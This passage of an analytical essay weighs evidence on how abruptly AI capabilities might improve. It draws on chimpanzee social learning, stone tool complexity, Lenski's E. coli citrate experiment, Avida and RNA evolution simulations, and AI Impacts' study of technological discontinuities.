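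Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this with a puzzle box at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open against a spring, put the ball into a hole in the drawer, and let the drawer close. Many of the 66 chimpanzees in two groups tried, but none succeeded in three months. The researchers then trained one female from each group in private, for about 20 minutes a day over eight days, and let the others watch her. Within two months, 14 others had learned the skill.

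Operating the box was therefore a latent ability, meaning one that a system does not yet show but could show after a small change in its training or environment. But the chimpanzees learned slowly and unreliably. Every successful learner had watched at least nine solutions, one had watched more than 250, and another chimpanzee watched 406 and never learned. The researchers could not tell whether the learners had copied the technique or only picked up which objects and places mattered.

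If the chimpanzees did copy it, they differ from humans in degree in this respect, which makes it more plausible that simple changes could have greatly improved their capacity for culture. We can learn much less about language from the experiment, because chimpanzees have nothing close to it and language may have required more than better copying.

### How suddenly human technology improved

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to date when hominins came to depend on cumulative culture, the build-up of improvements over generations. They counted the steps needed to make stone tools of different ages, using 62 manufacturing sequences from 57 sites (ScienceAlert, *a critical boom in technology traced back*). They estimated how complex tools can become without cumulative culture from the tools of other primates,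 the attempts of inexperienced people and random flaking. That baseline was one to six steps (Arizona State University, *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution*, 2024).

| Period | Steps needed to make a tool |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

The maximum rose by three steps in the 1.2 million years of the middle period and by 11 steps in the 600,000 years since, which is about seven times as fast, or about 3.4 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. This looks like a change of slope, but the data are too coarse to rule out a jump, because the last row combines tools made hundreds of thousands of years apart. Over the last 600,000 years, the average was one extra step in about 2,200 generations, which is too slow for anyone alive at the time to have noticed.

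More recent changes in the archaeological record also look less sudden than they once did. Many archaeologists once believed that modern behaviour appeared in a burst some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, when art, ornaments and elaborate toolkits became common in Europe. In 2000 Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that this seemed like a revolution only because researchers had concentrated on Europe, and that the same behaviours had appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at different places and times. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) lists abstract art, blades, barbed harpoon points and shell ornaments from African sites roughly 65,000 to 90,000 years old.

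Change was uneven even within one region. The flake-based toolkits of the Middle Stone Age appeared in Africa about 300,000 years ago, around the same time as the first fossils of our species. But *Longstanding behavioural stability in West Africa extends to the Middle Pleistocene* cites a site in Ethiopia where people were still making older-style hand-axes about 60,000 years after the new tools appeared elsewhere in eastern Africa. An average over many such groups would rise more smoothly than any one group's record.

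Early hominins probably never lost the knowledge of how to make stone tools. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap in time between early African sites long enough to suggest that hominins had lost and rediscovered the skill. But this is weak evidence of faithful copying, because the early tools were simple enough for individuals to reinvent, and repeated reinvention would also leave a record without long gaps.

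Culture therefore rose more abruptly than brain size, which roughly tripled over about 3 million years, or, as far as anyone can tell, the rate of genetic change. Population followed much later. By common rough estimates, the population was about 5 million at the start of farming some 12,000 years ago, 1 billion in 1800 and 8 billion in 2022. On average, it doubled about every 1,500 years until 1800 and about every 75 years after that.

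Reproductive fitness, the optimised metric, rose far less than technology did. Between the start of farming and 1800, the population grew by about 1.1% per 25-year generation, which means each person left an average of about 1.01 surviving successors. Since 1800 the average has been about 1.26. This pattern fits Christiano's fourth premise but is weak evidence for it. Any species that survives for long without overrunning its habitat must average close to one successor per individual, so average fitness would have looked fairly flat whatever else had happened.

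### Why other animals lack advanced culture

If culture was so valuable to humans, why did other animals not develop more of it? In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo considers chimpanzees fairly good at general skills such as memory and at social skills such as reading emotions, but very poor at cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. He offers three explanations, with a very rough probability that each is the most important:

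- Advanced cultural skills are not very useful to animals whose other mental skills fall short of the human level (40%).
- Natural selection does not directly favour advanced cultural skills in such animals (45%).
- Advanced cultural skills are too complex for such animals to acquire (15%).

Only the weak-selection explanation clearly supports Christiano. If culture becomes useful only once other skills are good enough, its value may rise sharply at that point under any method of optimisation. If culture is too complex for most animals, the right groundwork makes it much easier to add. AI systems might likewise gain an important skill quickly once they have the skills it depends on.

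#### Copying fidelity

Ngo supports the explanation from usefulness with an argument about copying errors. Suppose each person who has a skill tries to pass it to one other, who copies it correctly with probability *p*. The expected length of the chain, including the first person, is 1/(1 − *p*), the same sum as for improvements to AI that lead to further improvements. Raising *p* from 90% to 95% doubles the average chain from 10 people to 20, while raising it from 50% to 55% lengthens the chain only from 2 people to 2.2. A skill that lasts longer also gives people more opportunities to improve it or combine it with another, so a modest improvement in already accurate copying could greatly speed up cultural growth.

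Whether this implies a sudden rise depends on how fidelity improves. Halving the error rate always doubles the length of the chain, whether errors fall from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. If evolution halved the error rate at regular intervals, the chain's length would rise in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Skills also differ in difficulty, so animals may accurately copy a way of catching fish long before they can copy how to build a house, which would spread the gains over time.

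The same arithmetic applies to AI systems doing long tasks, as in the model of common failures. A system's usefulness for such tasks could rise quickly while its accuracy on single steps rose slowly, but its usefulness would also rise smoothly if the error rate fell smoothly.

Lewis and Laland simulated the growth of culture in a group that began with two of ten basic traits. In each of 5,000 events, the group invented a basic trait, combined two traits, modified one or lost one. The rate of loss stood in for copying fidelity, because a trait that people copy badly tends to disappear. Complex culture developed only when losses made up half of the events or fewer, and it became far richer when their share fell from 50% to 40%. The loss rate alone explained 75% of the variation in an overall measure of cultural complexity. The rate of combination explained 30%, and the rate of inventing basic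 traits explained almost none.

Simple arithmetic would predict a threshold at one half, since above that loss rate the group loses traits faster than it gains them. At a loss rate of 40%, the group makes a net gain of at most one trait every five events on average. After 50 events it is about ten traits ahead of a group that only breaks even, and after 5,000 it is up to 1,000 ahead. Lewis and Laland describe the effect of passing the threshold as a "massive leap", but they are comparing cultures that have had a long time to diverge. A species that crossed the threshold would see a change in how fast it accumulates traits, not a sudden jump in their number. Lewis and Laland also had no data on how accurately any real species copies, so the model cannot show how far chimpanzees are from the threshold.

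A simulation in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* gives more support to the idea of a barrier. When most individuals already learned from others, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeded 85%. When most individuals began by learning alone, which is more realistic, the threshold was close to 100%. Earlier models had also found a fitness valley, in which the first steps towards relying on others leave individuals worse off. Natural selection would tend to stop before crossing it, even if it favoured every useful skill. The simulation may exaggerate the barrier, because its designers deliberately made conditions hard for social learning. The valley is also shallower for a species that already learns socially, as chimpanzees do to some extent.

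#### What evolution was selecting

Selection for culture may have been weak because culture takes more than one individual. A speaker gains nothing from language without a listener, the listener may be deceived, and someone who shares useful information may get nothing in return. Ngo doubted that these obstacles explain everything, because many altruistic behaviours have overcome them, for example by starting among relatives. He still considered weak selection the most likely explanation, because he found it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

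In the discussion under the post, Shah objected to describing the absence of culture in animals as an oversight by evolution. He said evolution had been optimising for something else, just as his physicist had been working on physics before turning to algebra. Culture is useful for building a civilisation, but he argued that selection depends only on whether a monkey born with a little more capacity for culture would have more offspring, and he thought it would not. Ngo replied that culture eventually increases fitness a great deal, so he regarded saying that evolution was not optimising for culture as roughly equivalent to saying that it was optimising badly for fitness.

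The two descriptions lead to different forecasts about AI. If evolution was simply not selecting for culture, developers who do select for usefulness can expect to avoid its long delay. If evolution was a poor optimiser of fitness, unable to select for a large gain several steps away, developers avoid the delay only to the extent that they can look further ahead. Shah thinks they can look much further ahead. That is plausible, but the history of chimpanzees and humans can't confirm it, because it is a claim about human foresight.

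Ngo's thought experiment about breeding monkeys for civilisation would, if carried out, separate the possible explanations better than any fossil could. He chose monkeys because chimpanzees may already have so many of the necessary skills that they would improve sharply whatever the breeders did. If the monkeys improved steadily from the start, weak selection would explain most of the human leap. If they made no progress for thousands of generations and then improved rapidly, the structure of the abilities would explain it. Nobody has tried this, and the existing evidence mainly counts against the idea that copying itself was too complex for apes. Usefulness and selection remain hard to separate, because an ability that brings an individual little benefit will also be under weak selection.

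### Yudkowsky's argument from the space of designs

Yudkowsky argues from the modest number of genes separating humans from chimpanzees that, for some designs of mind, a small addition improves ability in many fields at once. As he put it in his exchange with Christiano, "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side." This argument does not depend on what evolution was selecting for. If such designs exist, AI developers may find one too, even if evolution did so by accident.

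This is a good argument that such designs exist. The human brain is capable of science even though evolution didn't select for scientific ability. Christiano's reply can't refute this evidence, but he doesn't need to refute it, because he already allowed that simple changes to a chimpanzee might bring large gains.

The argument is weaker on how suddenly the gains arrive. Few genes may have been added, but selection had about 240,000 generations to add them. The human genome also did not, in practice, open all those fields at once. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years and has practised nuclear physics for about one century. Hunter-gatherers had the ability to learn physics, but using it took a long accumulation of knowledge, tools and institutions. Yudkowsky acknowledges this accumulation but describes it as cognitive technology that needed no new biology and could therefore spread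 much faster than genetic change.

AI developers could be in a similar position if a system had the capacity for many new skills but lacked the right data, tools or instructions. The skills might then appear much faster than they did in humans, because most of the necessary knowledge already exists. But developers who continually test and sell their systems would probably find some of those skills early. Yudkowsky accepted that generality should grow at least somewhat differently when people optimise for it directly. He also thought that large neural networks were already broader but shallower than an animal at a similar stage. His argument therefore supports the possibility that a small change in design could produce a large gain, but it does not establish that the change will come late or all at once.

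### Pope's bottleneck between generations

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope attributes the human leap to culture rather than to the brain's design. Animals learn throughout their lives, but most of what they learn dies with them, and evolution keeps only a slight change in gene frequencies. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, so each individual makes about 1.2 billion updates while evolution makes one. If culture preserves just one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times as fast as genes can change. On this account, the brains of human ancestors improved smoothly, and progress jumped when culture let each generation pass on more of what it had learned.

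Pope argues that AI training contains no comparable waste. Developers put most of their computing power into one large system, whose training accumulates throughout, rather than training millions of small systems for a long time, deleting them all and keeping only a slight adjustment to the next starting point. They do train new systems from scratch, but each uses several times as much computing power as the one before. If each used ten times as much, all of its predecessors together would have used only about 11% as much as it did, so even perfect reuse of their training would add little. Pope also mentions a training method that used 10 to 40 times as much computing power on an inner learner as on the outer process. Researchers later removed almost all of the inner learning and got about the same performance.

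Pope concludes that evolution offers no evidence about the speed of AI progress. The mechanism does give a good reason to expect nothing as extreme as the human case. It also fits the stone tools, where the great increase came from accumulation rather than from any known leap in brain size. But there are several reasons not to dismiss the evidence from evolution entirely.

Pope's mechanism explains why escaping the bottleneck mattered so much, but not why humans escaped it and chimpanzees did not. Chimpanzees also learn throughout their lives, and at least some can learn a difficult skill from others. Some inherited difference must have carried humans past the point where knowledge starts to accumulate. If that difference was small, a small change to a learner produced an enormous gain, as Yudkowsky says. Pope's best response is that the size of the gain came from the billions of discarded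 updates, and that AI developers have no such reserve to draw on.

AI systems may have a smaller gap between what they learn and what they retain. Many don't update their parameters while people use them, so what they work out during a task is lost unless developers collect it for later training. Training has also moved somewhat closer to the two-level structure since Pope wrote. Developers now often have a model work through a long task, make a small adjustment based on the result, and discard the rest of the attempt. A cheap and reliable way to preserve what thousands of copies learn during use might speed up progress considerably. The gain would probably be far less than 100,000-fold, because a model's underlying abilities already carry over between tasks and developers already train on some of this material.

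The estimate of 100,000 is fragile, because it treats each update in a brain as equal to a generation of natural selection, and the fraction that culture preserves is a guess. Stone tools gained an average of one step every 55,000 years, which is too slow for hominins to have suddenly begun accumulating knowledge at anything like that rate. The bottleneck probably widened slowly, as copying and teaching improved and groups grew. That would make the human case less sudden than Pope's account suggests, and so a poorer model for a leap in AI. It would also mean that the mechanism is not understood well enough to rule out other causes. Someone who is 80% sure of Pope's account should still give evolution some weight for the remaining 20%.

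Pope allows that a fast takeoff is possible and names two routes to one, both of which depend on feedback between successive rounds of training. AI systems could contribute to AI research, in which case progress would speed up sharply at about the time their contributions overtook those of humans. They could also seek out new data that taught them useful skills. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and easier to study in advance, because developers can run experiments on weaker versions of both.

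## Experiments with evolving bacteria and digital organisms

Ngo's experiment of breeding monkeys for civilisation is hypothetical, but biologists have let bacteria and computer programs evolve for thousands of generations while measuring both their fitness and particular abilities. They keep the environment constant, so a sudden improvement can't come from a change in outside conditions, as it might have in human ancestors. They can also rerun evolution from an earlier point.

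### Fitness in twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain, in flasks of broth with a little glucose. Each day his laboratory moves 1% of every population into fresh broth, where the bacteria multiply about 100-fold before the glucose runs out. That takes 6.6 doublings, so an uninterrupted year yields some 2,400 generations. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them later.

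To measure fitness, researchers mix evolved bacteria with revived ancestors in equal numbers, let them compete for a day and count both. Relative fitness is the ratio of their growth rates:

w = ln(growth of evolved bacteria) / ln(growth of ancestors)

If the evolved bacteria multiply 150-fold and the ancestors 50-fold, w is 5.01/3.91, or 1.28.

In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues compared two curves with 50,000 generations of such measurements. One was a hyperbola, which levels off towards a ceiling. The other was a power law, which keeps rising ever more slowly:

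w = (1 + bt)^a

Here t is the number of generations, and a and b are constants. Lenski (2017) gives correlations of 0.969 and 0.981 with the average of the populations, so both curves fit well. But the power law fitted much better, and according to *What is adaptation by natural selection?* it also predicted later fitness accurately from the earlier data alone. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* notes that the power law has no upper limit. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.005, for example, fitness rises by 27% in the first 2,000 generations and by about 0.4% in the last 2,000 of the 50,000.

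In one model that produces a slowing rise in fitness, lineages carrying different beneficial mutations compete, and the mutations have diminishing returns, helping a bacterium less the fitter it already is. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that the slowing rise does little to distinguish this model from competing explanations.

The curve is smooth partly because it averages many populations over long intervals. During the first 2,000 generations or so, the fitness of a single population rose in steps, as one strongly beneficial mutation after another took over. A mutant with a 10% advantage goes from 10% to 90% of a population in about 63 generations, or under ten days, so samples taken 500 generations apart would miss the transition.

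On the illustrative curve, a 10% step equals about 700 generations of progress at the average rate for that early period. But two or three such steps would account for all the progress in the period, so the trend consisted of these steps. Later steps were smaller, which matches the earlier reasoning that a direct optimiser finds its largest nearby gains first and improves more steadily afterwards.

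### The population that evolved to eat citrate

The broth also contains about 12 molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, traces the citrate to a recipe made for a penicillin experiment around 1950 and never revised by later laboratories. *E. coli* can break down citrate inside the cell but can't bring it in when oxygen is present, because *citT*, its gene for a suitable transporter, stays off.

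On 25 January 2003 a researcher noticed that one of the twelve flasks was much cloudier than the others. Contamination had caused every earlier case of such cloudiness, so the laboratory discarded the population and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. The restarted population turned cloudy again in April. None of the colonies tested from 8 April could grow on citrate, but 70% to 97% of those from the following days could. The number of colonies had risen about 3.5-fold by 9 April. If citrate users accounted for the whole increase, they went from a tiny minority to 71% of the population in a day.

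Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, found that the ability itself was older. It had appeared by generation 31,500, when a stretch of DNA was duplicated and a copy of *citT* ended up next to a genetic switch that works in oxygen. When they engineered this change into a related strain, the bacteria took more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate after the glucose ran out. The laboratory transfers its populations every 24 hours, so the new ability was nearly useless, and the engineered strain had an advantage of only 1%.

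Further mutations then strengthened the ability. Blount and colleagues attributed the improvement to extra copies of the duplicated DNA, while later work emphasised a mutation that activates a second transporter. By generation 33,000 some bacteria could use all the citrate each day, and the population soon grew several-fold. This expansion came about 1,500 generations, or seven and a half months, after the first known citrate user. Searching for rare citrate users could therefore have given months of warning, compared with about a day from watching only the cloudiness of the flask.

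When the bacteria evolved the ability to grow on citrate, fitness, the optimised metric, jumped too. If a lineage gains two extra doublings a day from citrate, on top of its usual 6.6, its fitness rises by about 30%. On the illustrative curve, fitness at that stage was rising by about 0.3% per 1,000 generations, so the same gain would have taken more than 80,000 generations at the earlier rate.

#### Replaying evolution

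Citrate use might have taken so long to evolve because it required one extremely rare mutation, which could happen at any time, or because it depended on earlier mutations. To find out which, Blount and his co-workers revived frozen bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again, in experiments first published in 2008.

They tested 270 strains, each grown from a single cell. Thirteen strains, all from generation 20,000 or later, produced a total of 17 new citrate users. The researchers found none among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor. The branch that had produced the first citrate users had the highest success rate, with 8 of 37 strains producing new ones, compared with 4 of 152 from two other branches that lived alongside it. Blount and colleagues concluded that at least two earlier mutations had made citrate use easier to evolve. After those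 mutations the ability was latent, but the change that would reveal it was still very rare.

### Why the first step took so long

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, asked what the first citrate mutation would have been worth at other times. They inserted an equivalent of it into 25 strains and measured how each fared against a version without it. In the lineage that eventually used citrate, the value of the mutation fell and then recovered:

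| Strains from | Effect of the first citrate mutation on fitness |
|---|---|
| The ancestor and its early descendants | +1.7% |
| Generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% |
| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4%, indistinguishable from zero |
| Generation 29,000 onwards | +2.4% |

The early benefit is uncertain because it is close to the smallest difference the method can detect. If it was real, the first step towards citrate use was beneficial from the first day of the experiment. Leon and colleagues explain that this step did not become established because it competed with mutations that improved growth on glucose by much more. Suppose a citrate mutant with a 1% advantage and a glucose mutant with a 10% advantage start in equal numbers. After 200 generations, or 30 days, the glucose mutant outnumbers the citrate mutant by about 260,000 to 1. The citrate mutant disappears before further mutations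 can improve its use of citrate.

Adaptation to glucose probably then made importing citrate harmful, because some of the mutations that spread altered the cell's metabolism. The first step towards using citrate became one of the best available only when the metabolism had changed again and large gains on glucose had become scarce. Selection on citrate use therefore reversed twice while the environment stayed constant. Christiano's second premise, that an ability can come under strong selection after long neglect, does not require outside conditions to change. The value of one ability can depend on the others an organism already has, as with the techniques of early humans.

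Citrate use evolves much faster when the bacteria need citrate to grow. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, grew *E. coli* on citrate alone, or on citrate plus enough glucose or glycerol for only about six generations. When they added glucose or glycerol, they transferred the bacteria weekly instead of daily. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using strains, with the earliest mutations appearing within 12 generations and the improvements within 100. Lenski's own ancestral strain produced several within nine weeks. Van Hofwegen and colleagues called the rarity of citrate use in Lenski's experiment an artefact of its conditions. Leon and colleagues agree that starvation makes even a weak ability to use citrate valuable. A bacterium that needs 60 hours to start growing on citrate gains almost nothing in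 a one-day cycle but has days left to grow in a one-week cycle.

The broth contained citrate throughout, and the full ability to eat it would have been enormously useful from the start, but the optimised metric stayed close to its slowing trend for about 33,000 generations and then jumped. Progress towards a useful ability is therefore gradual only if a crude version is also useful, and more useful than the other improvements available. The weekly transfers met these conditions, but the daily transfers did not. Christiano expects the market for AI to resemble the weekly transfers, because customers will pay for a slow or unreliable version.

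Chance also played a large part. The other eleven populations started from the same strain in the same broth, but none has evolved the ability in the two decades since (Minnich and Hovde, 2025, *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*). One success in twelve populations is compatible with a chance of anywhere from 0.2% to 38% per population, so the experiment gives only a very rough estimate of how often such jumps occur.

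### Rewarding the steps to a complex function

In Avida, researchers can choose which intermediate abilities bring a benefit, which is hard to do with bacteria. Avida is a computer system populated by digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started each population with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions that could reproduce but do nothing else.

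A program ran faster if it performed any of nine logical operations on strings of 32 binary digits. The hardest, EQU (short for "equals"), takes two strings and returns a 1 wherever their digits match. It requires using the only available logical instruction at least five times. The easiest operations multiplied a program's speed by 2, harder ones by 4, 8 or 16, and EQU by 32. A program received no reward for an operation if even one of the 32 digits was wrong.

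When all nine operations earned rewards, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When only EQU earned a reward, none of 50 populations evolved it, even though they went through more genomes on average, about 21 million each compared with 12 million. The researchers also tested 36 environments in which one or two of the simpler operations earned no reward. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations (34%), including at least one in each environment. The evolution of EQU therefore depended on rewards for simpler operations, but not on a reward for any particular one.

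The simpler operations helped because programs reused parts of them. In one closely analysed population, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. It needed 35 of them for EQU, and it also used 22 of those 35 for simpler operations. Selection had kept these instructions for their immediate benefits until one more mutation combined them in a way that performed EQU.

But EQU arrived suddenly. In 19 of the 23 successful populations, the first program to perform it differed by a single mutation from a parent that couldn't. In the population analysed closely, that mutation added the 32-fold reward for EQU and removed a 4-fold reward for a simpler operation, so the program ran eight times as fast, other things being equal. The mutation just before it had cut fitness by more than half, and only two individuals ever carried it, but when the researchers reversed that earlier mutation,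 the program could no longer perform EQU.

Rewarding intermediate steps can thus make an ability reachable without making it arrive gradually. The size of the last step depends on how much extra reward the finished ability earns and on the scale used to measure it. A program that performs all eight simpler operations runs 2²⁰ times as fast as one that performs none, and adding EQU raises this to 2²⁵. EQU therefore accounts for 97% of the final speed on a linear scale, but a fifth of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Wiser (2015) found that fitness in Avida follows the same kind of power law as in the bacteria, which suggests that large individual steps are compatible with an orderly long-term curve.

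Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function that could be built from useful simpler ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this. Their reply is sound as a defence of evolution, but it limits the lesson for AI. The experiment shows how much difference it makes to reward simpler functions along the way, not how often valuable abilities can be built from simpler ones that are rewarded. Even with these rewards, more than half the populations failed to evolve EQU in the time allowed.

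### Hidden change in RNA

The simulations described earlier, in which fitness stalled and then leapt, gave no credit for partial success. In 1998, Walter Fontana and Peter Schuster ran a simulation that did, using populations of RNA, a chain molecule built from four chemical letters, which folds into a shape that depends on the order of the letters. The molecules copied themselves with errors, and they copied faster the more closely their shape resembled a fixed target. Even so, the population's average resemblance to the target stayed level for long periods and then improved abruptly.

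This happens because many different sequences fold into the same shape. *Chance and Necessity in Evolution* calls these sequences a "neutral network", because they are connected by single-letter changes that don't affect fitness. While a population is on a plateau, its sequences keep changing but their shape and fitness stay the same. The population drifts through the network until it happens to reach a rare region where one more change produces a better shape.

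A rough calculation shows why drifting helps. A molecule of 76 letters has 228 variants that differ from it by one letter. If none of these has a better shape, a population that never drifted would be stuck. But suppose 30% of them, or about 68, fold into the original shape. Each of these also has 228 variants, so a population that spreads to them can test up to 15,000 more sequences, and it can reach many more by drifting further.

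There is therefore little warning before the plateau ends. If the chance of escaping is 1 in 1,000 per generation, the average wait is 1,000 generations, but one wait in ten will exceed 2,300. Someone reading the sequences would see constant change without knowing which changes mattered. Better measurement of fitness would not help, because the drift does not move the population towards the target in any way that raises fitness.

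These simulations are stronger evidence against Christiano's fourth premise than the earlier ones, because finer-grained rewards did not remove the sudden rises. *Chance and Necessity in Evolution* concludes that some changes of shape must be discontinuous whatever the target. Because of how RNA sequences fold, some new shapes can't arise by small adjustments to an old one. Whether AI systems behave similarly depends on how their abilities arise from their internal parameters, so the RNA results can't settle that question.

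### Simple goals and no foresight

Each of these systems has very few ways to succeed, which makes jumps in the optimised metric more likely. Citrate held about 92% of the carbon in the broth's two food sources, so one new ability could greatly increase a population's food supply. AI's usefulness is spread over thousands of tasks, so a sudden gain on one would barely change the total. The total could still jump if a single improvement raised ability on most tasks at once, as Yudkowsky thinks a better design for a mind could.

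The experiments are also small compared with natural evolution. An Avida population produced about 12 million genomes, while more than 10⁷⁰ are possible at the starting length alone. The bacterial experiments are larger, with billions of mutations in each population, but they have run for only a few decades and in one kind of broth. Longer experiments would turn some of the failures into late successes, but would not necessarily make those successes more gradual.

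The larger difference is that people can aim at an ability that is missing, whereas bacteria and programs in Avida cannot. Blount describes a 1998 study, five years before anyone noticed the cloudy flask, in which researchers gave another strain of *E. coli* many copies of the *citT* gene in a permanently active form, and the bacteria became able to eat citrate in the presence of oxygen. The researchers didn't need a favourable sequence of earlier mutations, but they did need to know that the transporter existed and to think of switching it on.

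## How often human technologies have jumped

The history of technology is a closer test of Christiano's forecast than evolution is, because engineers have foresight. If he is right, quantities that many people are working hard to improve should rarely jump. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, looked for jumps in past technologies and found dozens, mostly in quantities that the technologies were not mainly meant to improve.

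### Jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts gathered about 90 suggestions by asking online, offering a bounty and searching for abrupt-looking graphs, so the trends are not a random sample. About 50 suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished. For each technology they examined, the researchers looked for something measurable it might have improved, and their choice depended heavily on what data they could find.

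They measured each jump as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years since the previous record. A device that brought 100 years' worth of progress five years after the last record would count as a jump of 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

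This method misses some sudden progress. If a quantity stalls for a century and then returns to its old trend in one leap, the jump counts as zero. A regular series of plateaus and leaps, like those in some of the evolutionary simulations, might therefore be counted as having no jumps. AI Impacts also excludes cases where a quantity first rises above zero, because otherwise every new kind of product would count as an infinite jump.

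Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and there were 88 such jumps in total. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events caused all of them:

| Event | Quantity that jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
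| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
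| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature for conducting electricity without resistance | 140 |

On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend. Grace (2020), one of the researchers, concluded in an update, *Discontinuous progress in history*, that such jumps were more common than she had previously thought, but still not very common.

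About a third of the trends contained a large robust jump, but this is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They may also have missed some, because they examined many trends for only part of their history. Missing data can also create false jumps. Two obscure cotton gins (machines that remove seeds from cotton) appear to be more than 1,000 years ahead of their time, perhaps only because records of earlier machines have not survived.

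The size of a jump also depends on the curve used for the past trend. If ship size was growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead. But the researchers based the trend on the size of British warships, which fits a hyperbola better. A hyperbola grows ever faster towards a fixed date. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead, and all the jumps in warship size disappear.

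Jumps often came with a change in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace had not checked this pattern carefully. If the pattern is real, a jump suggests that progress will be faster afterwards than it was before.

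### Whether the builders were pursuing what jumped

AI Impacts made a rough version of the comparison that Christiano's argument calls for. Its researchers called a quantity a feature if it was desirable but not the main purpose of the work, such as the size of a ship, and a performance proxy if it was close to that purpose, such as the cotton cleaned per worker per day.

| Kind of quantity | Trends | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more |
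|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Performance proxies for products | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Features jumped far more often than performance proxies, as Christiano would expect. But there were only six performance proxies for products, and the 73 jumps in product features are not independent. Probably at least half come from ships and tall structures, where the researchers counted the same event in several similar trends. The three trends that took costs into account came closest to tracking usefulness, and none of them jumped, but they were especially hard to measure, so jumps would have been easy to miss.

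The classification also doesn't record how hard anyone was trying to improve each quantity. Grace listed as an open question whether trends jump less when more effort goes more directly into maximising them. Sorting the largest cases by their builders' aims can illustrate this idea but not test it, because anyone who already knows which trends jumped can find a reason to put a case that doesn't fit the idea into the group where it would.

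Some of the jumps look like by-products of pursuing another goal. Germany built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and its shells rose about 25 miles because a shell that travels so far must also go high. The designers of intercontinental missiles needed range, and a missile that coasts across the Atlantic has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in the earlier trend reached 288. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its commercial value apparently did not jump, since its owners never filled its holds and lost money on it for years.

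Other jumps occurred in quantities that people were directly trying to improve. The promoters of the transatlantic telegraph wanted faster messages. The first cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month, but a ship took over a week to carry a message. Physicists wanted superconductors that worked at higher temperatures, and in 1987 the record rose from around 30 degrees above absolute zero to over 90, although the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30. People were also directly trying to increase the energy of particle accelerators, the capacity of transatlantic cables and the strength of chess programs, but none of these jumped by even ten years' progress.

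The transatlantic telegraph resembles the digital organisms that earned nothing for a partly correct answer, because a cable that stops halfway across the ocean carries no messages. Telegraphs had been useful on land for years, but they did not speed up messages between Europe and America until a cable spanned the whole distance.

The first non-stop transatlantic flight had a similar cause. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, could reach about 30 miles an hour, so with enough range it would have been only about six years of progress ahead of the ocean liners. Aircraft became faster every year, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly 1,600 miles without landing. By 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the flight, aircraft were about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

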